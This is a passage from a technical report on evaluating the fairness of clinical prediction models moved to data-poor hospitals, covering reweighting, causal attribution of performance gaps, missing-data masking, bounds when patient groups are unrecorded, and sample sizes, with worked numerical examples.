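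None of these results shows whether a model moved to a poorer country worked as well there for women as for men, or for rural patients as for urban ones. Yang and colleagues wanted to compare demographic groups in Vietnam, but their data were too incomplete. They compared errors by clinical measurements instead and found that the Oxford model missed infections more often in patients with low white blood cell counts. The cirrhosis study's abstract gives results by country income but not by sex or age. Schrouff and colleagues are a partial exception, because they compared patient groups when they moved a skin-disease model from the United States to Colombia.

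Demographic data alone would not have been enough to check the joint XGBoost model for fairness in Ho Chi Minh City. The model flagged almost everybody, and a model that flags everybody satisfies equalized odds perfectly. If half of the 276 infected patients were women and all three missed infections were among them, sensitivity would be 97.8% for women and 100% for men, a negligible gap. An evaluator would have to compare the groups at a threshold the hospital could use, or compare their calibration.

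Some researchers examine disparities within lower-income countries. In *Evaluating algorithmic fairness of machine learning models*, Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2025) assessed models that predict underweight, overweight and excess body fat across socioeconomic and caste groups in India. Their data came from a national study of ageing in which survey teams visit and measure people. Such data avoid many of the gaps in hospital records, so the results may not apply to a model that relies on those records.

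Studies that use routine records can still miss outcomes. The South African study reports that its data may omit some deaths and link some records to the wrong patients. The model also needs a blood oxygen reading, which could limit its use in poorer settings, where staff may lack the equipment.

Many patients never enter the data. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, a systematic review, found that more than 69% of the training datasets in its field came from Europe and North America. It also warns that clinical registries under-represent rural, indigenous and low-income people. The studies from poorer countries described here have a similar weakness, because much of their data comes from large referral hospitals. The 364 test patients in Ho Chi Minh City, for example, don't include farmers who couldn't afford the journey, so even a full breakdown by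 wealth or rural residence would cover only people who were able to get there.

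## How can one tell which difference between sites changed the disparity?

When the British Covid-19 model failed in Vietnam, the patients, the thermometers and the type of ward had all changed, so the results couldn't show which change was responsible. The remedy depends on the cause, because a hospital with different patients may need a retrained model, while one where nurses skip a measurement may need more nurses. An evaluator with data from both sites can test which variables differ, then estimate how much each difference contributed to the change in a disparity.

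### Testing one variable at a time

Schrouff and colleagues test for differences in three steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of the patient's group, the predictors, the outcome and any other variables that both sites record.
2. For each variable, balance its causes across the two sites by reweighting the patients.
3. Test whether the variable's average still differs between the sites. If it does, add an arrow to it from the site variable, *S*.

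The second step keeps one difference between the hospitals from being mistaken for another. Older patients deteriorate more often, so a hospital with more of them will have more deteriorations even if nothing else differs. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 patients from each of the two invented hospitals, and 10% of younger patients and 20% of older patients deteriorate at both. The evaluator weights each patient by one divided by the probability that a patient in the same age group, drawn from the pooled data, came from the same hospital. Of the 1,300 older patients, 500 came from the network, so each of those 500 has a weight of 1,300 / 500 = 2.6.

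| | Network | District hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are older | 50% | 80% |
| Weight of each older patient | 2.6 | 1.625 |
| Weight of each younger patient | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Deterioration rate before weighting | 15% | 18% |
| Deterioration rate after weighting | 16.5% | 16.5% |

The weighted rates match, so the graph needs an arrow from *S* to age but none from *S* to deterioration. If 30% of the district hospital's older patients deteriorated, its weighted rate would be 23%, and the graph would also need an arrow from *S* to deterioration.

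When there are many causes to balance, it isn't possible to count patients in each category like this. Schrouff and colleagues train a classifier to predict which site a patient came from, and use its probabilities to set the weights. They repeat the test on 100 random resamples of the data. They also cap some weights at 10, because a few patients with very large weights can make the result unstable, although the cap leaves some of the imbalance in place. For images, they test the output of a diagnostic model instead of the pixels, so they can miss any difference that the model ignores. The test compares only averages, so it can also miss a difference in spread.

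To check for false alarms, the team compared random samples of one dataset with each other. The tests found a difference in 2% to 8.5% of comparisons, close to the intended 5%, but the rate varied more with smaller samples. The team then removed some younger acne patients from one sample. The tests correctly found changes in age and in the mix of skin conditions, and none in the images.

### A skin model moved from the United States to Colombia

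The first case study concerned a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, age and sex. It chooses among 26 common conditions and a category for everything else. The team trained it on 12,024 adult cases from an American teledermatology service, in which doctors diagnose from photographs, and tested it on 1,843 cases from a similar service in Colombia. These are the shares of cases in which the right condition was among the model's top three guesses:

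| Age | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| 30 to 44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45 to 64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65 and over | 87.8% | 69.0% |

The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 points in the United States and 12.86 in Colombia. The gap is very probably larger in Colombia, but its size is uncertain because the Colombian data included only 226 patients over 65. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 5 to 20 points. The model was more accurate for the 544 Colombian children (85.3%) than for any adult group, although its training data contained only adults.

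Other gaps hardly changed. Accuracy differed between men and women by about one point in both countries, and the largest gap between skin-type groups was 6 points in the United States and 5.5 in Colombia. The groups with the darkest skin were small, with 53 American and 131 Colombian patients.

The tests found differences in all three parts of the graph:

- **Groups.** The median age was 40 in the United States and 44 in Colombia. The mix of men and women was similar.
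- **Conditions.** After the team balanced age and sex, 3 of the 27 categories were significantly more or less common in Colombia. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the American data.
- **Images.** The images still differed after the team balanced age, sex and condition. Older women with one kind of harmless growth had a median of three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data, though the second figure comes from only 18 cases.

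All three kinds of difference were present, so none of the conditions that guarantee a stable gap held. The tests do not show how much each difference contributed to the 12-point increase. The one clue, based on few patients, is that accuracy for the harmless growth rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States, so a different mix of medical conditions can't be the whole explanation.

The team also tested the model on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The largest age gap there was 21 points, and 25 of the 27 categories differed significantly from the American data. These clinics see many more cancers, but they also supplied 12 times as many cases as Colombia, which makes small differences easier to detect. The number of significant tests is therefore a poor measure of how different two sites are.

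The test for conditions is also limited by differences in how the sites diagnose them. Biopsies had confirmed some of the Australian diagnoses, while the American ones came from the opinions of several clinicians. The test would find a difference even if a condition seemed more common at one site only because doctors there diagnose it differently.

### An intensive care model moved to cardiac units

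In the second case study, the team moved its Boston model from general intensive care to cardiac units. The model uses data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict whether the stay will last more than three days. The test included 10,442 cardiac patients.

| Accuracy | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| Women | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Men | 79.2% | 80.7% |
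| 18 to 29 | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| 30 to 44 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| 45 to 64 | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| 65 and over | 76.6% | 77.2% |

The gap between the sexes grew because accuracy rose by 1.5 points for men and was almost unchanged for women.

The largest age gap barely changed. Schrouff and colleagues call patients aged 45 to 64 under-served in the general units, but the table shows them going from about average accuracy to 3.5 points above average. Patients over 65 had the lowest accuracy in both kinds of unit. An evaluator who compared only the largest gap would have missed the change in the middle-aged group.

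The graph for this model also included past illnesses and treatments:

| Variable | Balanced for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Nothing | Cardiac patients were older and more often male |
| Past illnesses | Age and sex | 5 of 30 differed |
| Treatments | Age, sex and past illnesses | Differed |
| Laboratory results and vital signs | The above and treatments | No difference found (*p* = 0.45) |
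| Stay of more than three days | The above and treatments | No difference found (*p* = 0.18) |

The variables in the last two rows may still behave differently in the two kinds of unit. The classifier that set the weights could tell cardiac patients from general ones 87% of the time, so few patients in one kind of unit had a close match in the other. Schrouff and colleagues warn that the test for length of stay may therefore have had too little power to find a real difference. They recommend using such tests to find potential problems, never to certify that a variable is stable.

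The results for past illnesses are also doubtful. They rely on data from before the current admission, and many of the 30 tests were invalid because so few patients had such data. The graph also omits the reason for admission, which affects every variable in the graph but was missing from the data.

### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues propose a comparison that shows whether a particular variable explains a group's performance. The evaluator chooses a control variable, *C*, then reweights everyone at a site so that they have the same mix of *C* as the group. The statistic *T* is the difference that remains:

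*T* = average performance in the group − weighted average performance in the whole population

where each patient's weight is *P*(group | *C*), the probability that a patient with that value of *C* belongs to the group. These weights lie between 0 and 1, so no single patient can dominate the result.

In the severity example, the model catches 50% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones. At the target, 80% of group B's cases are mild. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases there. The control variable is severity, and the calculation uses only the cases because the measure is sensitivity.

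| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the comparison group | 500 | 500 |
| Cases in group B | 800 | 200 |
| Weight (share of these cases in group B) | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Total weight | 800 | 200 |
| Sensitivity in both groups | 50% | 90% |

The weighted sensitivity is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, which equals group B's sensitivity, so *T* is zero. Without the weights, group B is 6 points below the overall figure of 64%. Severity therefore explains the whole gap at the target. At the source, both groups had the same severity mix and there was no gap, so the change in the disparity came from the change in severity.

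If the model catches only 40% of group B's mild cases, its sensitivity for the group falls to 50%, the weighted figure is 53%, and *T* is about −3 points. *T* understates the problem because the standard population includes group B. Reweighting only the comparison group to match group B's mix would give that group a sensitivity of 58%, which is 8 points above group B's. Pfohl and colleagues mention this version but warn that it can produce extreme weights when the groups have little in common.

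What a zero means depends on the control variable:

| Control variable | Meaning of *T* = 0 | When to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | The group performs differently only because it has a different mix of predictors | The same predictors carry the same risk in every group, and the model does not use the group |
| Outcome | The group performs differently only because the outcome is more or less common in it | The outcome looks the same in every group, and the model does not use the group |
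| The model's score | The group performs differently only because it has a different mix of scores, and a given score means the same risk as for everyone else | The model is the best possible one that uses the group |

Controlling for the outcome makes no difference if the measure is sensitivity, which already considers only patients who have the outcome.

The comparison can mislead when a model fits the data badly. Suppose the developers trained the model mostly on severe cases, and it catches only 10% of mild ones in both groups. Sensitivity is then 50% in the comparison group and 26% in group B. *T* is still zero when the evaluator controls for severity, because the model misses mild cases equally often in both groups. Severity appears to explain the 24-point gap, but a better model would cut the gap to 12 points. Controlling for the score has a similar weakness, since a poor model's scores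 can correspond to the same risk in every group. An evaluator therefore needs some evidence that a better model isn't available before accepting a zero *T* as justification for the gap.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on census data from California, comparing racial and ethnic groups. The predictors explained much of the difference in performance for a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They explained less for a model that predicted who had public health insurance. The method can show this without a causal graph, but explaining it is harder without one.

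### Dividing a change among its causes

The next question is how many points of a change each difference explains. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the effect of different predictors from the effect of a different relationship between predictors and outcome. Suppose a model's average error for older patients rises from 16% to 35%:

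| Older patients | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are borderline | 20% | 50% |
| Error for clear-cut patients | 10% | 10% |
| Error for borderline patients | 40% | 60% |
| Average error | 16% | 35% |

The target site has more borderline patients than the source, and the model is wrong about them more often there. If we change the mix of patients first, the average error rises from 16% to 25%, and applying the new error rate then raises it to 35%, so the mix accounts for 9 points and the relationship for 10. If we change the relationship first, the error rises from 16% to 20% and then to 35%, so the mix accounts for 15 points and the relationship for 4.

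One solution is to average over every possible order, which gives each cause its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Here the mix gets 12 points and the relationship 7. Cai and colleagues instead measure the effect of the relationship on a shared population, made up mainly of the kinds of patients that are common at both sites. Their method divides the change into three terms:

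1. The change in error from the source's patients to the shared population, with the source's relationship (3.5 points in the example).
2. The change from the source's relationship to the target's, within the shared population (6.3 points).
3. The change in error from the shared population to the target's patients, with the target's relationship (9.2 points).

The first and third terms, which together measure the effect of the mix, add up to 12.7 points, close to the Shapley value. Each term can also suggest a different remedy. In one of the team's tests on census data, a model that predicted employment was trained only on people aged 25 or under. When the team applied the model to all ages, the third term was the largest, and collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented in the training data, the first term was larger, and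 reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

These methods explain a change in average performance, but it takes only a subtraction to apply them to a disparity. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) gives the identity:

gap at target = gap at source + change in one group − change in the other

An evaluator can therefore divide up the change within each group and subtract the results. Suppose the share of borderline patients among the young rises from 20% to 30% and the relationship stays the same:

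| | Older | Younger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at source | 16% | 16% | 0 points |
| Effect of a different mix | +12 | +3 | +9 |
| Effect of a different relationship | +7 | 0 | +7 |
| Error at target | 35% | 19% | 16 points |

Of the new 16-point gap, 9 points come from the mix of patients and 7 from the relationship. The same approach works for sensitivity if the evaluator uses only patients with the outcome. It does not work directly for AUROC, which is an average over pairs of patients rather than individuals.

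### Attributing the change to particular variables

A model may have a hundred inputs, so attributing a change in its performance to "a different mix of predictors" is vague. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) use a causal graph to divide the data into mechanisms, each of which describes how one variable depends on its direct causes. For every combination of mechanisms, they reweight the source data to estimate how the model would perform if only those mechanisms changed to match the target site. Each mechanism's Shapley value is its share of the total change in performance. The shares add up to the total, a mechanism that is the same at both sites gets zero, and changes that improve performance offset those that worsen it.

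The causal graph has to come from medical knowledge. If flu is more common at the target site, more patients there will have a fever. Using a graph in which flu causes fever, one would attribute the change to flu, but with the arrow reversed, one could attribute some or all of it to fever. Zhang and colleagues show that two such explanations can produce the same change in performance, and that one generally cannot tell from data alone which is right.

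The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. Earlier research had found only small drops in performance in this setting, so they removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known difference. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so a higher score is worse. Age accounted for 29.5% of the increase in the score (0.0108 of 0.0366). Retraining the model with more older patients reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%.

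This is good evidence that the method can detect a difference introduced by researchers. It is weaker evidence that the method correctly explains the other 70% of the increase, because the true causes are unknown. The team also used only 250 patients from the South. An evaluator could analyse a disparity by running the method separately in each group and subtracting the Shapley values. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the same approach to medical images.

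Most hospitals don't have a complete causal graph of their data. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, need only a division of the variables into baseline facts, such as age and sex, and everything else. They first split the change in performance into three parts:

- the effect of different baseline facts;
- the effect of different values of the other predictors among patients with the same baseline facts;
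- the effect of different outcomes among patients with the same predictors.

They then score each variable by how well it explains the second and third parts, with confidence intervals.

One test used a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general and 53% for patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the predictors. Comparing averages didn't show which predictors were important, since nearly all of them differed significantly. The team's method singled out two diagnosis codes, one for drug-related or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. This made sense to the hospital's clinicians, because more than 80% of its heart failure patients had a history of substance use.

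An evaluator could calculate the three main parts within each group and subtract one group's values from the other's. The scores for individual variables are harder to use for a disparity because they measure the share of the variation in performance changes that each variable explains. Subtracting one group's score from another's would therefore not give a number of points.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that tests whether performance fell by more than a tolerable amount in any group of patients above a minimum size. It tests separately for falls due to differences in the predictors and falls due to a different relationship between the predictors and the outcome. If it finds such a group, it searches for a small set of variables that could explain the fall. These yes-or-no tests require less data than estimating every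 effect, and they can find a badly affected group that nobody thought to check, such as older patients with kidney disease. An evaluator worried about a particular disparity would still have to measure it directly, because the group that SHIFT finds may include patients of both sexes or several ethnicities.

SHIFT can also mislead in small samples. Its first stage can easily miss an affected group, and its second stage may leave too many explanations because it keeps every one that the data don't rule out.

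### What the methods need

All these methods depend on overlap, meaning that similar patients appear in both populations being compared. If the district hospital treats snakebites and the network never does, no weighting of the network's patients can show how the model would perform on snakebites. The method of Zhang and colleagues requires the source to include every kind of patient found at the target. The method of Cai and colleagues relaxes this requirement by using the shared population, but it can't determine whether an error on a patient with no counterpart at the source comes from the patient's unusual predictors or from a different relationship between predictors and outcome. To explain a disparity, the evaluator needs overlap within each group, because a hospital could have plenty of overlap overall and almost none in a group such as women over 80.

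The sites must also record the same variables. The American skin data included symptoms and medical history, but the Colombian data did not, so Schrouff and colleagues left both out of the graph. Cai and colleagues left education out of a model that predicted employment, trained it on West Virginia data, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and their method attributed much of the drop to a different relationship between predictors and outcome. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. A hospital that doesn't record malnutrition could get a similar result, and its evaluator might wrongly blame slow treatment.

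An evaluator also needs outcomes from the target. Without them, the evaluator can apply the source's error rates to the target's patients to estimate the effect of a different mix of patients, but can't estimate the effect of a different relationship between predictors and outcomes. Each group needs enough outcomes, because splitting a sample by group makes every estimate less precise, and subtracting one estimate from another combines their errors. Feng and colleagues had 3,750 patients from each population for their hospital test.

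### Leaving missing values out of the graph

Schrouff and colleagues leave missing values to future research, and their graphs have no variable for whether staff recorded something. At a hospital with incomplete records, this omission can lead to a convincing but wrong conclusion about which difference between sites changed the disparity.

Suppose that 40% of older patients at both invented hospitals breathe fast. Of these, 35% deteriorate, compared with 10% of the others, so 20% deteriorate overall. The network records every respiratory rate, but nurses at the district hospital record only a random half, and the software fills in a normal value for the rest.

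| Older patients | Network | District hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share with fast breathing in the data | 40% | 20% |
| Risk if the data show fast breathing | 35% | 35% |
| Risk if the data show normal breathing | 10% | 16% |
| Share of cases with fast breathing in the data | 70% | 35% |

The patients and their care are identical, but the tests would show two differences. Fast breathing appears to be rarer at the district hospital, which wrongly suggests that its patients arrive less ill. Patients with apparently normal breathing also deteriorate more often there, which wrongly suggests worse treatment.

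If the model flags everyone with fast breathing, its sensitivity for older patients falls from 70% to 35%. If we compared the hospitals while controlling for recorded respiratory rate, we would attribute the entire fall to milder cases. That explanation was right in the severity example but is wrong here, where the remedy is for nurses to count breaths more often.

The evaluator can avoid this mistake by adding a variable to the graph for whether nurses recorded the rate. Among patients with a recorded rate, 40% breathe fast at both hospitals and the risks are the same, so the only arrow from *S* goes to the new variable. The evaluator can also measure how much the recording matters by deleting a random half of the older patients' rates from the network's data and running the model again. Its sensitivity would fall to 35%, which accounts for the whole change.

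Both steps work only if the nurses skipped patients at random. If they count breaths only for patients who look breathless, the patients with recorded breathing rates will differ between the hospitals even though the full populations are the same. The evaluator would then need a sample of paper charts.

Unrecorded outcomes cause a similar problem. If the district hospital records only half of older patients' deteriorations, their apparent risk is halved at every respiratory rate, as it would be if treatment were much better. Feng and colleagues note that a large effect from a different relationship between predictors and outcome may reflect a real difference in risk, a missing predictor, or differences in how the outcome is defined or measured. They list different rates of missing data as a possible reason for a large effect from the predictors. Their method can identify the diagnosis code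 that matters most, but staff still have to find out whether the illness is really rarer at their hospital or doctors don't enter the code.

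## What can be checked when the data-poor site has few patients, outcomes or group labels?

A hospital with no recorded outcomes can still estimate a model's sensitivity for each group if patients with the same characteristics face the same risk there as at the source. A hospital that doesn't record which group its patients belong to can usually calculate only a range for a disparity, often a wide one. A hospital with few patients can rule out only large disparities.

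### Borrowing outcomes from the source

Suppose the district hospital has its patients' vital signs and test results but doesn't know who deteriorated. The network does know this about its own patients. An evaluator can therefore reweight the network's patients to resemble the district hospital's. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, give two conditions for this to work:

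- Patients with the same characteristics have the same chance of each outcome at both sites.
- Every kind of patient found at the target could also appear at the source.

The prediction model doesn't have to be correct. The characteristics can also include facts the model doesn't use, such as malnutrition, as long as both sites record them.

Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, apply the idea to sensitivity:

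sensitivity at target = total weight of flagged source cases / total weight of all source cases

As before, a patient's weight is how common their characteristics are at the target divided by how common they are at the source. To check fairness, the evaluator does the calculation within each group and subtracts one group's result from the other's.

In the earlier breathing example, 40 of every 100 older patients in the network breathe fast, and a model that flags the fast-breathing patients catches 14 of the 20 who deteriorate. If 60% of older patients at the district hospital breathe fast, each fast-breathing network patient gets a weight of 60 / 40 = 1.5, and each of the others gets 40 / 60 = 0.67. The 14 flagged cases then count as 21 and the 6 missed cases as 4, so the estimated sensitivity is 21 / 25 = 84%.

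In a simulation from the 2021 paper, the model made larger errors on the kinds of patient that were more common at the target. Its average squared error was 22.5 in the source data and 45.8 at the target. The weighted estimate, which used no outcomes from the target, also averaged 45.8.

The 2024 paper tested a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The outcomes came from two large American screening trials, and the target population was everyone in the United States who met the entry criteria for one of those trials. A national health survey included 219 such people, who represented about 8.5 million. They had smoked for longer than the trial participants and had more heart disease and diabetes.

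| | Trial data, unweighted | Weighted to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 83% |
| Specificity | 67% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The AUROC barely changed, but sensitivity rose by 22 points and specificity fell by 27. Nobody could check the weighted figures, because the survey data included no cancer diagnoses. The paper also doesn't compare patient groups.

An evaluator can instead use the source data to estimate each target patient's risk, then divide the total risk of the flagged patients by the total risk of all patients. In the lung cancer data, this gave a sensitivity of 84%. Combining the weights with the risk estimates gives the right answer in large samples if either is correct. This helps because weighting alone can do badly if the model behind the weights is poor, as *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022)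 notes. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, developed similar methods for the AUROC, which compares pairs of patients. In the weighted version, each pair's weight is the product of the two patients' weights.

### What if the risks differ?

Without outcomes from the target, an evaluator can't test whether patients with the same characteristics face the same risk at both sites. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) sets out three rival assumptions for an evaluator who knows the target's overall outcome rate but not individual outcomes. Suppose again that 20% of the emergency model's older patients deteriorate in the network and 30% at the district hospital. The three assumptions give quite different results:

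| What stays the same between the sites | Share flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk among flagged patients and among unflagged patients | 65% | 87% | 40% |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | 34% | 60% | 53% |
| Neither: the odds of being flagged and of having each other cause of the outcome all rise by the same factor | 38% | 63% | 49% |

The first assumption is a crude form of the assumption behind reweighting. Without needing any outcomes, the evaluator can compare the three with the share of older patients that the model actually flags at the district hospital. A share near 34% would be strong evidence against the first assumption.

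Asiaee and Aryan suggest using the target's unlabelled data to estimate each group's outcome rate, if only outcome rates differ between the sites. The simplest way is to rearrange the formula for the share flagged:

outcome rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the older patients, this gives (33.75 − 22.5) / (60 − 22.5) = 30%. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) estimates the AUROC at a target site that has no outcome data, and also allows for changes in outcome rates.

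The evaluator can also test how much the answer depends on the assumption, as in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023). One way is to multiply every patient's odds of deterioration by a range of plausible factors. In the fast-breathing example, raising the factor from one half to two moves the estimated sensitivity only from 86% to 81%, but moves PPV from 21% to 52%. If the hospital knows its overall outcome rate, perhaps from a death register, that rate determines the factor.

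### When the sites record a variable differently

Reweighting fails if the same entry means different things at the two sites. This happened in the earlier example of two hospitals with identical older patients, where half of the district hospital's respiratory rates were missing and the software treated them as normal.

| Older patients | More of them breathe fast | Half the rates are missing |
|---|---|---|
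| Share with fast breathing in the district data | 60% | 20% |
| Weight of a network patient with fast breathing | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of any other network patient | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Estimated sensitivity at the district hospital | 84% | 47% |
| True sensitivity | 84% | 35% |

The last column uses network patients whose breathing really was normal to represent the district hospital's "normal" patients, some of whom were breathing fast. The estimate is 12 points too high. If nurses record every rate for younger patients, the estimated gap between the age groups will be wrong by the same amount.

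Knowing the true outcome rate does little to correct the estimated sensitivity here. The weighted data imply that 15% of older patients deteriorate, but the true figure is 20%. Raising everyone's odds by the same factor to match 20% lowers the estimated sensitivity only to 44%, because missing values raise the risk only among "normal" patients. The mismatch between 15% and 20% is still a useful sign that something is wrong.

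### Masking the source's records

The deletion test from the earlier example works better here. The evaluator deletes values from the network's records until they have the same gaps as the district hospital's, then runs the model on them.

The evaluator has to know how much to delete, but hospital records often don't distinguish a missing entry from a true negative. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) found that one regional health-care provider had recorded a Covid-19 vaccination for 40.5% of 121,329 adults. According to public health data, 76% to 90% of adults in the region had been vaccinated. Many of the adults with no recorded vaccination had presumably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium, but their records looked the same as those of unvaccinated people.

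Zhou and colleagues prove that the evaluator doesn't need to know the true rate of missing entries at either site. If the sites' patients are alike and entries go missing at random, it is enough to compare how often each item appears:

share of source entries to delete = 1 − (share of patients with the entry at target / share with it at source)

In the breathing example, this is 1 − 20 / 40 = 50%. The researchers used masked data to retrain models, but an evaluator can also use them to test an existing one. For a fairness check, the evaluator should calculate the share separately for each group, since nurses may skip the measurement more often in one group.

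Reweighting can work again if the district hospital's software marks missing rates as missing and the gaps are random or depend only on facts that both hospitals always record. But if a network records every rate, its evaluator would still have to mask some of them to create patients with missing rates.

The evaluator can mask values in the source network's records but can't restore values the network never recorded, so the target's records must be at least as incomplete as the source's for every input. In tests that combined real patient or customer characteristics with artificial outcomes, retraining on masked data did about as well as training on labelled target data when this condition held.

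It did not hold when Zhou and colleagues moved models between two real American hospitals to predict death within 48 hours:

| AUROC | Tested at hospital 1 | Tested at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the same hospital | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| Trained at the other hospital | 0.593 | 0.576 |
| Trained at the other hospital, with masking | 0.555 | 0.511 |

Masking made the models worse. The hospitals probably also had different patients, and their doctors may have chosen tests according to how ill a patient looked.

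Both of those problems are likely at a data-poor hospital. If diabetes is half as common there as in the network, the formula will treat the difference as missing records, and the evaluator will wrongly delete half of the network's diabetes diagnoses. If nurses choose whose breaths to count, the share of missing values reveals little about sensitivity. In the breathing example, nurses count breaths for 20 of every 40 fast-breathing older patients, and 14 of the 40 will deteriorate. The model's sensitivity is still 70% if those 20 include all 14, but zero if they include none. An evaluator can try several deletion rules and report the range of results, but only somebody who has watched the nurses can say which rule is realistic. Masking also can't reproduce the effects of a badly calibrated thermometer or a different disease.

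### When nobody recorded the patients' groups

Some hospitals don't record ethnicity, income or caste. If ethnicity is missing, an evaluator might combine the hospital's data, which contain predictions, outcomes and postcodes, with a census that contains ethnicity and postcodes. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that two such datasets, however large, generally can't determine the exact disparity between groups, only a range for it.

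Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients from each of two postcodes. According to the census, 90% of the people in the first postcode and 10% in the second belong to group B, and everyone else belongs to group A. The model flags 300 patients in the first postcode and 200 in the second.

1. In the first postcode, 100 patients belong to group A. At most 100 of the 300 flagged patients can therefore be in group A, so between 200 and 300 are in group B.
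2. In the second postcode, 100 patients belong to group B, so between 0 and 100 of the 200 flagged patients are in group B.
3. Altogether, the model flags between 200 and 400 of the 1,000 patients in group B, and the rest of the 500 flagged patients are in group A.

The model therefore flags 20% to 40% of group B and 10% to 30% of group A. Group B's rate could be anywhere from 10 percentage points lower than group A's to 30 points higher.

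A common shortcut is to guess each patient's group. In the United States, software often estimates a person's race from their surname and address. If we assigned everyone to the larger group in their postcode, the model would appear to flag 30% of group B and 20% of group A, a gap of 10 points. If we instead assumed that the model flags both groups equally often within each postcode, the gap would be 8 points. Both gaps are possible, as is every other value in the range. Kallus and colleagues cite studies of mortgage lending in which guessed race tended to exaggerate the true disparity. They also cite research showing that the result depends heavily on how high the estimated probability must be before the software assigns a race.

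Sensitivity is even harder to compare because it depends on a small number of patients. Suppose 200 patients in each postcode deteriorate and the model flags 120 of them. Sensitivity is 60% in both postcodes, but the gap between the groups could be up to 89 percentage points in either direction. For example, all 80 missed cases in the first postcode could be among its 100 group A patients.

Better information about patients' groups quickly narrows the range of possible gaps. If the postcodes were 99% and 1% group B, the gap in flagging would be between 8 and 12 points, and the gap in sensitivity would be at most 10 points in either direction. Kallus and colleagues got narrow ranges in a study of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, where genetic data predicted race very well. They got wide ranges in a study of mortgages, using income and location.

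The calculation also assumes that a hospital's patients from each postcode have the same ethnic mix as that postcode's residents. This may be wrong where one group can't afford hospital care. Asking patients their ethnicity directly would usually be better. If the hospital has reliable outcome data, staff could ask a random sample of the patients who deteriorated, or their families, and the evaluator could compare the model's sensitivity between ethnic groups without census data.

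### How many patients are enough?

Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the outcome, so a hospital with thousands of patients may still have too few cases. If a model's sensitivity is 80% in both groups and each group has *n* cases, the 95% margin of error for the gap is

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

| Cases in each group | Margin of error, in points | Patients needed in each group if 5% have the outcome |
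|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17.5 | 800 |
| 100 | 11.1 | 2,000 |
| 490 | 5.0 | 9,800 |

With 40 cases per group, an evaluator who found no gap could not rule out a true gap of 17 points. A hospital that sees 1,000 patients from each group a year would need nearly ten years of data to reduce the margin of error to 5 points. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap would need even more data, roughly 1,000 cases in each group.

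Adding patients from the larger group helps only a little. If the smaller group has 40 cases, the margin of error can't fall below 12.4 points, however many cases the other group has. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate the sample size needed for several common fairness measures when groups differ in size.

False positive rates are easier to compare than sensitivities because most patients do not have the outcome. With 800 patients in each group, 40 of whom have the outcome, the gap between two false positive rates near 10% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. In its first year, a small hospital could therefore compare false positive rates and the share of patients flagged in each group, long before it had enough cases to compare sensitivities.

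Estimates of calibration are also uncertain in small samples. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated Covid-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 outcomes. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from about zero to 30% across the studies. A well-calibrated model checked in two groups of 100 patients could therefore easily look badly miscalibrated in one of them by chance.

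Riley and colleagues treat the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 patients with the outcome as only a starting point. They calculate the sample size needed for each performance measure from the expected outcome rate, AUROC, calibration and spread of predictions, and use the largest result. The free software pmvalsampsize does most of the calculations. Their method is for a whole population, so an evaluator who wants equally precise results for each group would have to run it once per group.

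### Very small groups

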